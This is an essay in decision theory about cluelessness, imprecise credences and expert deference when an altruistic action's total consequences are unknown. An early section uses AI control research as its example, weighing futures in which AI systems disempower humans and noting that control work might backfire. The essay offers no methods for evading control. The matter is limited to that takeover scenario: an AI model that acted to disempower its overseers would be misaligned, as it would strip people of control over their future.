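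A critic could say that understanding how something works can't limit the effects of things you are unaware of, since those are outside your understanding by definition. The record of success answers this objection better than the understanding does. Everyone who has eaten a sandwich was exposed to whatever dangers sandwiches have, including any that nobody had thought of. If those dangers were large and common, people would have noticed the deaths.

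The same record only covers effects that people would have noticed. You can learn very little from it about what your lunch does to the climate, and nothing about its effects over a million years. When Iceland was choosing between hydropower and coal, coal had a long record of heating buildings, but that record didn't show what coal was doing to the atmosphere. So DiGiovanni claims only that we can compare everyday actions at the scale where we have understanding and experience. The sandwich may be clearly better than an apple for the person eating it, yet incomparable with the apple in its total effects on the cosmos.

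### Why total consequences may be different

DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which tries to limit the harm that AI systems could do even if their goals conflict with ours. He divides possible futures into those shaped by AIs that have disempowered humans, those shaped by relatively benevolent humans, those shaped by relatively malevolent humans, and all others. Suppose the research makes the AI-shaped future 2 percentage points less likely. The benevolent future then becomes 1 point more likely, the malevolent one 0.1 points, and everything else 0.9 points.

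In one of his calculations, the AI future is worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and everything else 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the research is worth

$$0.01 \times 2 - 0.02 \times 0.7 - 0.001 \times 0.2 = 0.0058$$

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122 and the research does harm. DiGiovanni thinks we can't rule out the lower figure, because we have only a rough idea of how differently humans and AIs would reflect on their values or cooperate with others. The changes in probability are uncertain too. For instance, the research might make companies complacent, and so make an AI takeover more likely.

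He says that these numbers are made up, and that this is the point, since nobody has better ones. The example shows how reversals happen, but made-up numbers can't show that a reasonable person has to take the lower figure seriously. Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, think that reasonable credences are much more constrained. For example, they don't believe that any reasonable set of credences includes one on which efforts to reduce risks from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire.

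You can't eliminate the catch-all by dividing the future into categories that cover every case. Suppose you classify futures by whether AI systems are sentient, whether the public sympathises with them, and so on. Ten yes-or-no features like these already give 1,024 categories, each needing a probability and a value. Each category would still contain very different futures, including some that nobody has thought of, so each would need its own small catch-all.

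DiGiovanni's other evidence is that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their judgements. One of his examples is the campaign against beef that may lead people to eat more small animals. Faster technological progress has historically been good for people, but it could be bad now if it mainly leaves less time for making AI safe. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. These people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably not have considered the benefits of science.

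A discovery can reverse a judgement without revealing any new harm. Suppose you think each person working on one cause does 11 units of good and each person working on another does 10, so you persuade somebody to switch from the second to the first. You then learn that each person working on the first does only 9. Their work still does good, but the switch you caused now looks like a loss of 1 unit instead of a gain of 1.

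These reversals are good evidence that more will come, but weaker evidence of how often. People remember and retell the dramatic cases, and a fair count would also include all the judgements that survived further thought. As West argued, some of the people involved may also have been less confident beforehand than the story suggests. But nobody has checked even the surviving judgements against an action's total effects, so a better count still wouldn't give an altruist the kind of track record the sandwich-eater has.

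### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Critics have attacked every premise of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett report that the 76 competition essays didn't significantly change the judges' minds, though two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Clifton.

A natural reply to the project example is to set the value of the catch-all to zero. If you have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad, the possible benefits and harms should balance, and you can fund the project for the expected gain of 9. MacAskill has defended this reply in the case where small actions change who is born over thousands of years. Because those changes could equally do great harm or great good, he relies on the effects he can estimate.

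This is convincing when you have no more reason to expect harm than benefit. If you drive to work by a different road, you may delay other drivers and so change which children they later conceive, but you have no reason to think those children will be worse people. Greaves distinguishes such cases from what she calls complex cluelessness, where you have some reasons to expect one action's unforeseen effects to be systematically better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and can't tell how the reasons balance.

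DiGiovanni thinks altruists are usually in the second position, partly because each discovery should change their opinion of what remains undiscovered. Suppose you first think the catch-all is equally likely to be worth −60 or 60, for an average of zero. Then you discover a harm that the project might do. How you should revise your estimate of the remaining unknown effects depends on how likely you were to make that discovery if the catch-all was worth −60, compared with if it was worth 60.

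| How likely the discovery was | New average for the catch-all | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely if the unknown effects are bad | −20 | −2 |
| Equally likely either way | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as likely if the unknown effects are good | 20 | 2 |

The bottom row could be right, even though the top row may seem the obvious one, because critics may look hardest for faults in projects that are doing well. People may also notice more reasons for a project if they like taking action, and more reasons against it if they are cautious. The reasons you think of also depend on whom you talk to and what you happen to have read. DiGiovanni thinks we know too little about how these influences combine to say which row applies.

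Robi Rahman, commenting on the argument, welcomes this. He argues that if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answers that the information points in several directions and doesn't show what the overall correction should be. This is different from having no information, which might have justified leaving the estimate alone.

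The point about discoveries doesn't refute the balanced view by itself, because a perfect reasoner who values the catch-all at zero also expects to change that value after a discovery, but can't predict in which direction. The point is a problem for altruists because they have already made many discoveries, by a process they don't understand well. Even if zero was a reasonable starting value, they would need a reason to think the value is still zero after everything they have learned since.

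### Whether a best guess is good enough

If zero is hard to justify, perhaps some other number is better. That would fit Greaves and MacAskill's view that unawareness is no deeper a problem than ordinary uncertainty. Greaves has also described the discomfort of making up numbers when the decision depends on exactly which ones you pick. Nate Soares, another critic of imprecision, argues that this discomfort doesn't justify refusing to give a number. He says that if someone holds a gun to your head and demands a precise answer, you should give the best one you can.

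DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that we should sometimes decline to say whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely. The objection to giving a probability in these cases is that the number would be arbitrary, not that it would be hard or unpleasant to choose. Someone forced at gunpoint to give a number has to say something, but this doesn't show that her evidence supports her answer. Similarly, someone who has to either fund a project or not will do one or the other, but may have no impartial reason for the choice.

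Most people accept some imprecision when they think about an ordinary case. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend how likely it is to rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". The answer is silly because nobody could have grounds for the last few digits. Clifton concludes that we should ask how imprecise our beliefs should be in a particular case, not whether imprecision is ever acceptable.

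Someone who favours precision can explain the friend's mistake differently. Grilo (2026) says in a forum post that when he calls something 10 per cent likely, he means a rational being with his evidence would have a credence close to 10 per cent. The being's credence is exact, but Grilo rounds it because his own memory and reasoning are limited. On this view, the friend is silly to claim to know so many digits of an ideal reasoner's credence, even though the digits exist. This explanation works well for rain, where rounding hardly matters. For the project, though, Grilo would have to say whether the ideal reasoner's figure for the catch-all is above or below −90, which isn't a matter of rounding.

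Gregory Lewis offers a more modest defence of best guesses. He argues that if our intuitions about which actions are better are even slightly more accurate than chance, we always have some reason to prefer the action that intuitively seems better.

Being right more often than not isn't enough if the losses are larger than the gains, as with the driver approaching the blind intersection. Lewis could answer that we have no reason to expect larger losses than gains, but that is another claim that unknown effects balance, and it needs its own defence.

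DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences are better than chance. Some indirect evidence is encouraging, such as people's success at near-term forecasting, but the intuitions may also reflect which ideas happened to occur to us or which ones we find interesting. If their accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, then even with equal stakes (gaining 10 if they are right and losing 10 if they are wrong), the expected value of following them could be anywhere from −2 to 2. Lewis might say that his intuition about how to weigh this evidence is better than chance, but DiGiovanni would then ask what supports that intuition.

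If we knew that someone's gut feelings about total consequences were usually right, and right when it mattered most, we could follow them and ignore the range in the table. We could know this only from a record of success at judging total consequences, and no such record exists. If a feeling only slightly favours the project, it works like the small bonus, which moved the range to −2 to 22 and left the options incomparable.

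Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman also say that people who use precise numbers make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni asks how anyone could measure this. You could compare the average results of different methods over many past decisions, but you would have to assume that the altruist's decision resembles a typical one of those. This is a fair point about total consequences, but it doesn't affect the claim that precise estimates work well for decisions whose results people have checked.

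Forecasting is the best candidate for a skill that might carry over to judging which actions are better. The political experts in Tetlock's early study did badly, but later tournaments identified "superforecasters", who do much better than chance at questions such as when a war will end. They can do this without listing every way the war might go. Lewis thinks that judging actions presents similar challenges, so the forecasters' success should give us some confidence in our guesses.

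DiGiovanni replies that the similarity is too weak. Wars depend on people and governments behaving in fairly familiar ways, so what a forecaster overlooks is usually a variation on something she knows. But an action's total effects may depend on things with no precedent, such as how a civilisation behaves after it has spread through space. An altruist also has to estimate how much an action changes the probability of an outcome and how valuable the outcome is, which takes different skills from predicting whether it will happen. Superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate, and DiGiovanni takes this as a sign that their skill doesn't extend to such questions.

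He does suggest that researchers could investigate the question by trying various forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered important new considerations at different rates, and seeing which methods hold up best as such discoveries become more frequent. Researchers would still have to extrapolate the results to a future unlike any of those fields. But Lewis's reply would be much more persuasive if some methods hardly got worse as discoveries became more frequent, and much weaker if all of them got worse quickly.

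### Elga's two bets

A more ambitious reply is that a perfectly rational agent would never have imprecise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, starts with a case that seems to favour imprecision. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. No number seems right for how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, and better computers or a better brain wouldn't seem to help, because the evidence is so unspecific. You might say your credence is a range, from 0.1 to 0.8.

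Elga argues against this with two bets. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow covers that range, you care only about money, and you know that someone will offer you bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value at credence 0.1 | Expected value at credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
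| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |

Each bet is good at one end of your range and bad at the other, so each seems optional. You could refuse A and then refuse B, even though you knew from the start that accepting both would give you $5 whatever the weather. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both. Someone with a precise credence would always accept at least one, because A is worth taking at any credence below 0.6 and B at any above 0.4.

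He considers several ways of avoiding this result. You could bet as though your credence were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. But if your evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, it is strange for that evidence to support an exact price for every bet. Alternatively, your range could narrow whenever you act, so that refusing A leaves you fairly confident of rain and willing to accept B. Then putting on a raincoat would also make you more confident of rain, although you had learned nothing about the weather.

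You could also plan to accept B if you refuse A, or hold that refusing both is irrational even though each refusal is rational on its own. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused A and is now considering B. In the other, she was never offered A. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both, and accepting or refusing B will have the same effect on her money from then on. Elga thinks the same choices about B must therefore be rational in both situations, but plans and rules about sequences distinguish between them.

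Michael St Jules, in the discussion of Grilo's post, suggests that Sally should accept A, because she might end up refusing both bets if she doesn't. Grilo objects that imprecise credences were supposed to leave A optional, and St Jules replies that they do only when A is the only bet on offer. This answer is promising because B can then be optional in both of Sally's situations. But it relies on letting her ignore cases where accepting A is merely incomparable with refusing it, and that rule needs its own defence.

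DiGiovanni rejects an assumption behind arguments of this kind, that the rational choice at each step doesn't depend on the steps already taken. He finds this assumption much less plausible than his normative premise. People who agree with Elga about Sally will find the assumption more plausible than the premise, and nothing about altruism or unawareness will settle that disagreement.

Incomparability also causes a problem for deference, as a 2010 puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare shows. Suppose you find prizes A and B incomparable. A coin toss has determined which prize is in the left-hand box and which is in the right, and someone has added £1 to the left-hand box. You seem to have a reason to choose that box, since each box is equally likely to contain either prize and only the left one has the extra £1. But if you knew how the coin had landed, you would be comparing A plus £1 with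 B, or B plus £1 with A, and £1 isn't enough to settle either choice. So you prefer the left-hand box even though you know that your better-informed self would have no preference.

Some philosophers treat this conflict as a reason to reject incomparability. DiGiovanni answers that we can't use a principle about deference to work out which of two actions has the better expected consequences, so it can't justify an impartial preference between them. He is right that the puzzle gives no reason to choose A over B. But it could still show that something is wrong with calling them incomparable, which would count against the conceptual premise without supporting any particular ranking.

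Similarly, even if Elga is right that a perfectly rational agent has precise credences, this doesn't tell an altruist what those credences are. As Elga points out, it also doesn't mean that only one set is permissible. Suppose one altruist values the project's catch-all at −100 and another values it at −50. The first gets a total of −1 and refuses to fund the project, while the second gets 4 and funds it. Both could have precise credences, and each could still ask the other to justify the value they chose.

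Grilo goes further than Elga and thinks that the evidence supports exactly one set of credences. But he also says that when the effects of interventions are very uncertain, choosing which to support would be close to arbitrary, even with precise probabilities. He would prioritise research that reduces the uncertainty. DiGiovanni treats research as another action whose total effects we would have to compare with those of the alternatives.

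## Following a verdict whose reasons you cannot see

You have to choose between two interventions, A and B, and can't tell which has the better total consequences. A researcher has examined evidence that you can't inspect. You have independent grounds for thinking she knows more than you about how A and B compare, and she judges consequences by the same impartial standard as you. She reports that A has the better expected consequences, and that is all you learn.

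This sealed analysis is the central case in *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*. Its author appears to be the forum member jc. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists an entry under jc's name titled "Two kinds of deference and the normative premise". jc thinks the report changes your evidence about A and B even though you can't reproduce the analysis, just as a doctor's advice changes a patient's evidence about two treatments.

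jc turns this into a principle called Evidential Deference. Suppose you have adequate grounds for treating someone as better informed about the impartial consequences of A and B. Evidence that she impartially prefers A can then give you a reason to prefer A, and the reason concerns consequences. The principle makes an exception if you have some specific reason not to trust her on this question.

DiGiovanni's normative premise is that to prefer A impartially, you need an argument that your idealised self would value it more highly. jc points out that the researcher's verdict is evidence about what your idealised self would conclude, even if it comes without the reasoning behind it. To exclude the verdict, DiGiovanni would have to require that you can reconstruct its justification in your own model of the consequences, a requirement the premise doesn't include.

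This seems right. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever even if you don't know how thermometers work. But then the premise doesn't need the revision jc proposes, because "Someone I have good grounds to trust has looked into it and favours A" is already an argument about what your idealised self would conclude. The disagreement is really about whether anyone has such grounds.

The principle also guarantees only a reason, which may be too weak to settle the choice. Suppose your credence that A is better could reasonably be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and that choosing A over B gains 10 if A is better and loses 10 if it is worse.

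| How many times likelier her report is if A is better than if it isn't | Your credence after the report | Expected gain from choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 | −4 to 6 |
| 2 | 0.46 to 0.89 | −0.8 to 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.63 to 0.94 | 2.6 to 8.8 |

With a factor of 4, A is better throughout the range and you can follow her advice. With a factor of 2, her report counts in favour of A, but the options are still incomparable. If you know only that the factor is between 1 and 4, you also have to allow for the lowest figure in the first row, so you still can't compare the options.

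### Two boxes and twenty dollars

Philosophers had already used deference to argue against incomparability, but their arguments concern the structure of a person's preferences, and nobody in them reports on consequences. One is the puzzle of the two prize boxes, from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2021) presents it with two holidays as the prizes and an extra $20 in the larger box. Suppose the holidays are a week in Rome and a week in the Alps, and you can't rank them.

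| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Rome + $20 | Alps + $20 |
| Regular box | Alps | Rome |

You seem to have a reason to take the larger box, but your fully informed self would have no preference. If you are always allowed to share that lack of preference, you are allowed to leave the $20 behind.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that this kind of deference is the mistake. They accept that you may defer when you know which option your informed self would prefer, but you can't defer to everything you know about your informed self's preferences. Suppose one ticket wins a prize on heads and another wins the same prize on tails. Your informed self certainly won't be indifferent between them, yet you should be. Or suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. Your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets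 to not betting, but if the odds are poor, you shouldn't bet. Jill was in the same position with her three drugs. So anyone who thinks you should copy your informed self's lack of preference has to explain why that case is special.

They also argue directly for taking the $20. Imagine a third box that contains no money, just Rome if the coin landed heads and the Alps if it landed tails. The larger box is better than this one by $20 however the coin landed. The third box differs from the regular box only in which side of the coin goes with which holiday. If you don't care about that, you should prefer the larger box to the regular one too.

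Someone who believes in incomparability might insist that it matters which side of the coin goes with which holiday. Francis and Gustafsson reply by adding an option clearly worse than either holiday, such as eating poison. You wouldn't mind whether heads meant Rome and tails meant poison, or the other way round, and the same goes for the Alps and poison. They prove that you then shouldn't mind which side goes with Rome and which with the Alps, provided that your preferences are transitive and you ignore cases in which two gambles have the same result.

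DiGiovanni can accept all this, because the larger box is also better by his method. If Rome is worth $r$ dollars to you and the Alps are worth $s$ dollars, the regular box is worth $(r+s)/2$ and the larger box $(r+s)/2 + 20$. The larger box is better by 20 dollars whatever $r$ and $s$ are, even if you can't say which of them is greater. He only has to deny that you may always copy your informed self's lack of preference, and Francis and Gustafsson give him good reasons to deny it.

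### One coin toss, two lives

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) makes a related argument about what is good for several people. In its initial example, Patricia could become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better for her, and another $1,000 in salary wouldn't change that. Now suppose one coin toss will settle the careers of two people like her, and you can choose between two lotteries.

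| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
| Lottery 2, first person | Artist + $1,000 | Banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | Artist + $1,000 | Banker |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces two artists or two bankers. If an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, then both possible results of Lottery 2 seem incomparable with both possible results of Lottery 1. A principle called Negative Dominance holds that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's, so Lottery 2 isn't better than Lottery 1.

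But each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, and the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2. A second principle, Personal Good, says that a lottery is better overall if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's as good as before, so Lottery 2 is better. At least one of the assumptions must be given up, and the paper presents this as an argument against incomparability.

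Another version of the paper, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), gives a proof that requires improving only one of the two lives. It also extends the argument from single lives to groups. This matters for impartial altruists, who may think that each person's good is perfectly comparable but that some trade-offs between people, such as between total welfare and equality, are not.

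Tarsney and colleagues recognise that one could keep incomparability and reject one of the principles. Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good because it depends only on each person's prospects, not on how equal their lives turn out. But Tarsney and colleagues think people committed to incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. Suppose "incomparable" means that several complete rankings are acceptable. If a ranking puts the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, two better-paid artists are better than one of each, and if it puts the banker's life higher, two bankers are. So on every ranking, Lottery 2 has a possible outcome that is better than anything in Lottery 1, though which outcome that is depends on the ranking.

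Francis and Gustafsson give a simpler counterexample to Negative Dominance. You can choose either a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday, or an even gamble between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. If you value money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, you would presumably prefer the first job to the gamble. Yet you might not prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

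There is also a reason, unrelated to incomparability, to doubt one of the principles. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on how many people might exist. Anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life under the first lottery and a one-third chance under the second. But the populations are arranged so that total welfare is certain to be negative under the first and positive under the second. The two principles therefore conflict for anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare.

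DiGiovanni gives Tarsney and colleagues the same answer he gives Hare, which is that such principles don't show which option has the better expected consequences. jc agrees, and offers the sealed analysis because it does provide information about consequences.

The answer is correct about choosing but, as with Hare's puzzle, it doesn't protect his conceptual premise. A sound proof that nothing is incomparable would refute that premise, but this proof doesn't apply to his main cases. It concerns lotteries with definite probabilities, which an altruist who is unaware of most of an action's effects doesn't have. Tarsney and colleagues show that, on some further assumptions, anyone who can rank all outcomes can also rank all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. Even so, an altruist could rank every possible history of the cosmos and still be unable to compare two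 charities, because she doesn't know how likely each charity makes each history.

### When free information makes a good bet optional

According to Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The theorem doesn't hold for people with imprecise credences, so an altruist who has them can't use it to show that deference would help her.

In Elga's example of the stranger with the bag, suppose your credence that the next object is toothpaste spans 0.1 to 0.8. Someone has also tossed a fair coin and offers you a bet that wins £6 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Its expected value is £1, so you should accept. Before you do, a friend who has seen both the coin and the bag offers to tell you whether "heads" and "toothpaste" have the same truth value.

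If your friend says "both or neither", your credence in heads becomes your prior credence in toothpaste, 0.1 to 0.8, and the bet is worth anything from −£3 to £4. If your friend says "exactly one", your credence in heads becomes 0.2 to 0.9, and the bet is worth anything from −£2 to £5. Either answer makes accepting incomparable with declining, so you may decline. If you do, the free information has cost you £1 in expectation.

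In his proof, Good assumed that once you have the information, you can choose the best option in each case, but here neither case has one. Anyone with a single precise credence from the range would benefit from the information or at least lose nothing, but someone who keeps the whole range need not act as any of those people would.

jc cites a 2023 paper by Giacomo Molinari, *Trust the evidence*, which introduces two deference principles for imprecise probabilities. Under these principles, rational people with imprecise credences do defer to their better-informed selves. What Molinari restores is therefore the link between being better informed and deserving deference, without requiring anyone to start from precise credences. That removes one quick objection to Evidential Deference, that a person who refuses to assign exact probabilities has no way of deferring to anybody.

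jc needs something weaker than a general theory of this kind. Consider all the better-informed states of opinion that you have adequate grounds to treat as superior for comparing A and B. jc calls your own later states successors. If all of these better-informed states prefer A, you have evidence for A, and you don't have to say how likely you are to end up in any of them. If they disagree, the condition gives no verdict. It gives none in the coin example either, because both of your later selves lack a preference. By Francis and Gustafsson's argument, that is no reason to give up the preference for betting that you have now.

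### Agreement among the selves you can foresee

A theorem may seem to support this condition. If A is better than B whatever you learn from some inquiry, then A is better than B now, on every set of probabilities you consider reasonable.

Suppose the conservationist is about to find out whether the coming years will be wet or dry. On her figures, releasing the moth is better than uprooting the cactus by 12 if the years are wet and by 4 if they are dry. She can't say how likely either is, but any weighted average of 12 and 4 is positive, so she concludes that she should release the moth without waiting to find out.

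A biologist then tells her that the moth might become a pest. If this has a 25 per cent chance and would mean a loss of 40, the expected loss of 10 reduces both figures, to 2 and −6. The theorem was valid, but it covered only later selves who would consider the same possibilities as she did. jc objects to using the theorem because it assumes a fixed set of possibilities, while someone who is unaware of some possibilities expects her better-informed successors to use hypotheses that she doesn't have yet.

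So jc drops the theorem and appeals to DiGiovanni's own standard, which requires one option to be better on every plausible way of filling in the details. jc proposes that unanimity among better-informed states should count in the same way. Unlike your own ways of filling in the details, those states may include hypotheses you haven't thought of, so it is hard to see how you could know that they are unanimous.

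### Gathering information before choosing

jc answers that in some cases you can know this without predicting what anyone will believe. You could commit to A now. Or you could gather information first and then choose from a list that includes both A and B. Each successor will choose the option it ranks highest, and A will still be available. So every successor will think its own choice at least as good as A, and any successor that ranks another option higher will think its choice better. The unanimity comes from the way the options are arranged.

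In the table, the last column assumes that waiting makes every option worth 1 less.

| What your later self finds | What she chooses | Gain over committing to A now | Gain if waiting costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is worse by 5 | A | 0 | −1 |
| B is better by 3 | B | 3 | 2 |
| A and B are incomparable | A, by default | 0 | −1 |

The bottom row needs a rule that jc doesn't mention. A successor who finds the options incomparable has no highest-ranked option, and if she picked B, she wouldn't think her choice at least as good as A. The argument works if she decides in advance to do A unless she finds something better. The same rule would have protected the £1 in the coin example, since you would have taken the bet whatever your friend said. With this rule, gathering information is never worse than committing to A, and is strictly better if some successor might find a better option.

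However, if every later self is clueless, they all do A, and the inquiry achieves nothing. A strict preference for inquiry therefore requires some chance that a later self can compare the options. DiGiovanni allows that one could, given much more evidence and better models of the cosmos.

Unanimity also can't show that the successors deserve to be trusted. Someone who spent the waiting period reading horoscopes would also think her eventual choice at least as good as A. According to jc, biased successors don't count, and the standard for admitting successors should be demanding. The arrangement of the options ensures that the successors agree, so we have reason to care about their agreement only if their inquiry was good.

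jc adds two restrictions. The inquiry must not remove any options, and its own consequences must not be large enough to swamp the comparison.

People often break the first restriction without noticing. The conservationist can still release her moth next year, but the cactus will have spread by then, so that isn't the same option as releasing it now. As the last column of the table shows, even a small loss from delay destroys the unanimity, because a successor who ends up choosing A will wish you had started sooner. Waiting may still be worthwhile, but showing that means weighing the chance of finding something better against the loss from delay, and jc's argument was supposed to avoid such estimates. The restriction is easiest to meet when a deadline is some way off and nothing happens until then, as when a foundation will send out all its grants in December whichever charities it chooses.

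### Whether waiting is harmless

Unawareness is a more serious threat to the second restriction. Suppose the inquiry improves your choice by between 0 and 3, and its other effects could reasonably be worth anything from −20 to 20. Inquiring first is then worth between −20 and 23 compared with committing to A, so the two policies are incomparable. To meet the restriction, you would need to know that the inquiry has no large effects you haven't thought of. An altruist is no better able to know this about an inquiry than about any other action.

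A defender could say that the side effects of waiting are as likely to be good as bad. That is plausible if the inquiry consists of reading a report already on your desk. An hour's delay may change who is born centuries from now, but you have no more reason to expect harm than benefit, just as when you take a different road to work. jc needs only one such case, because DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of actions. If reading the report had any chance of leading to a justified comparison, and everything else balanced exactly, reading it first would be impartially better than not reading it.

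But a report that can change your choice can also change what you say to colleagues, which other projects you support and how confident you become. Those effects aren't random in the way traffic is. And an hour's reading is very unlikely to provide the evidence and the models of the cosmos that DiGiovanni has in mind. Producing those might take many researchers many years. The researchers would use money and talent that could have gone elsewhere, and publish findings that others could use well or badly. So the inquiries most likely to end our cluelessness seem least likely to meet jc's restriction.

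On similar grounds, DiGiovanni rejects the strategy of leaving hard choices to a wiser future. He thinks we can't control our influence on that future precisely enough, and that we picture the possible results too coarsely to compare them. jc replies that this counts against particular ways of deferring the choice but doesn't show that keeping options open never gives us an impartial reason to act. That's right, but anyone who gathers information has to do it in some particular way. The argument supports inquiring first only on a condition, and an altruist still has to find an inquiry that meets it.

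The issue matters in practice even for people who reject jc's version of the argument. DiGiovanni says that if you think you can justify, without arbitrary judgements, saving resources until the situation is clearer, you should do that instead of supporting popular interventions that depend on such judgements.

### Whether experts are just as clueless

A person can be worth deferring to without knowing how things will turn out, because an expected value is a summary of someone's uncertainty. The saver's adviser doesn't know whether the firm will win the contract, yet his credence can still improve her decision. The reader who commented on jc's essay objected that nobody, expert or not, has a correct model of an action's effects until the end of time, but deferring to someone doesn't require them to have such a model.

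The commenter's point about evidence is better. Even if you follow a financial adviser and make money, you can't find out what the other investment would have done for the world. In medicine, researchers partly overcome this problem by giving different treatments to large groups of similar patients. Nobody can do the same for the total consequences of two interventions, because each comparison would require a second universe.

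A version of the objection applies even if experts are not completely clueless, because the researcher could know far more than you do and still not know what matters. In the earlier example, the project's known effects were worth 10 with a probability of 0.9, and its catch-all could be worth anything from −120 to 120. If the researcher has studied the known effects for years and has good evidence that they are worth 12, the range for the project rises from between −3 and 21 to between −1.2 and 22.8. She has improved your estimate, but funding the project and not funding it are still incomparable.

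A researcher may tell you that the project is worth funding despite its unknown effects because she has assumed that they cancel out. Another might give the same verdict because she has found good evidence that the unknown effects can't be very bad. Only the second has told you what you needed to know about the catch-all, but you can't tell the two apart if you receive only the verdict. So although jc is right that you needn't see the evidence, you do need to know how the researcher dealt with what she couldn't foresee.

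jc's answer to the general worry is that DiGiovanni has admitted that states free of cluelessness are possible. That is enough to show that the principle could apply to someone, some day. A person deciding this year which charity to support needs grounds for thinking that her adviser is already in such a state.

### Grounds for trusting a verdict on total consequences

We can use the table of likelihoods at the start of the section to say what "adequate grounds" would be. With equal stakes, her report justifies choosing A only if it lifts your whole range above 0.5. If the bottom of your range is 0.3, her report must be more than 2.3 times as likely when A is better as when it isn't. If the bottom is 0.1, the factor must be more than 9, and if it is 0.01, more than 99. The factor must be this high even on the lowest estimate of her reliability that you consider reasonable. So the more severe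 your unawareness is, the more you need a sealed analysis, but the more reliable the adviser has to be before you can follow her.

For everyday choices, DiGiovanni relies on our understanding of how things work and our record of success. The researcher might give you enough understanding with a limited argument. She might show, for example, that A and B have the same unknown effects and differ only in ways she can measure, or that the unknown effects can't be bad enough to reverse the choice. She could outline the argument for you and keep the data confidential. A second expert with access to the data could check the argument for you.

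A record of success is harder to establish, since nobody can observe total consequences. As a partial substitute, researchers could write down their verdicts on many pairs of interventions, seal them, and count years later how many had been overturned by considerations that nobody had raised at the time. If one researcher's verdicts survived much more often than other people's, she would seem to be good at allowing for considerations she hadn't thought of. Her surviving verdicts could still be wrong about effects that nobody had yet discovered.

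jc treats it as an empirical question whether anyone now has adequate grounds to defer on a high-stakes altruistic choice, and allows that the answer may be no. For total consequences it probably is no, because nobody has yet produced either a convincing limit on the unknown effects or a record of this kind. The conservationist can follow her biologist on whether the moth will become a pest, since other introduced species have put the biologist's judgement to the test. If the biologist added that releasing the moth would also be better for the cosmos, her record with insects would be no reason to believe it.

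## Choosing when no ideal verdict can be estimated

A donor has £1,000 to give this year and is considering two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. In the near term the nets are clearly better, because they save lives. But the children who survive may have descendants who speed up technological progress or use up resources, and she can't tell how these effects balance. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) take this case from Mogensen and add figures to it in *Bracketing Cluelessness*.

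| | Child saved from malaria | Child granted a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If she funds wishes, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, so the donation is worth 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If she funds nets, that probability, p, could reasonably be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The nets are then worth 60 − 150p, which ranges from 15 down to −60, and they are the better choice only if p is below 0.36. No real donation could change the future this much, but the exaggeration makes it easy to see how a clear difference of 9 between the two children can be outweighed by a much larger uncertainty about everybody else.

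### Setting aside the effects she can't assess

Most people would tell her to fund the nets and stop worrying about the distant future. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this advice into a rule, which they call bracketing. In the bottom-up version, she asks which charity is better for each beneficiary. She sets aside anyone for whom she can't tell, and adds up the gains and losses for the rest. The nets are better by 10 for one child and worse by 1 for the other. She can't tell which charity is better for future people, so she leaves them out and funds the nets.

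This version can go badly wrong. Suppose she must choose between two projects whose effects on Dina, Eli and Fay depend on whether it rains, and she has no idea how likely that is.

| | Dina | Eli, if wet | Eli, if dry | Fay, if wet | Fay, if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Project B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

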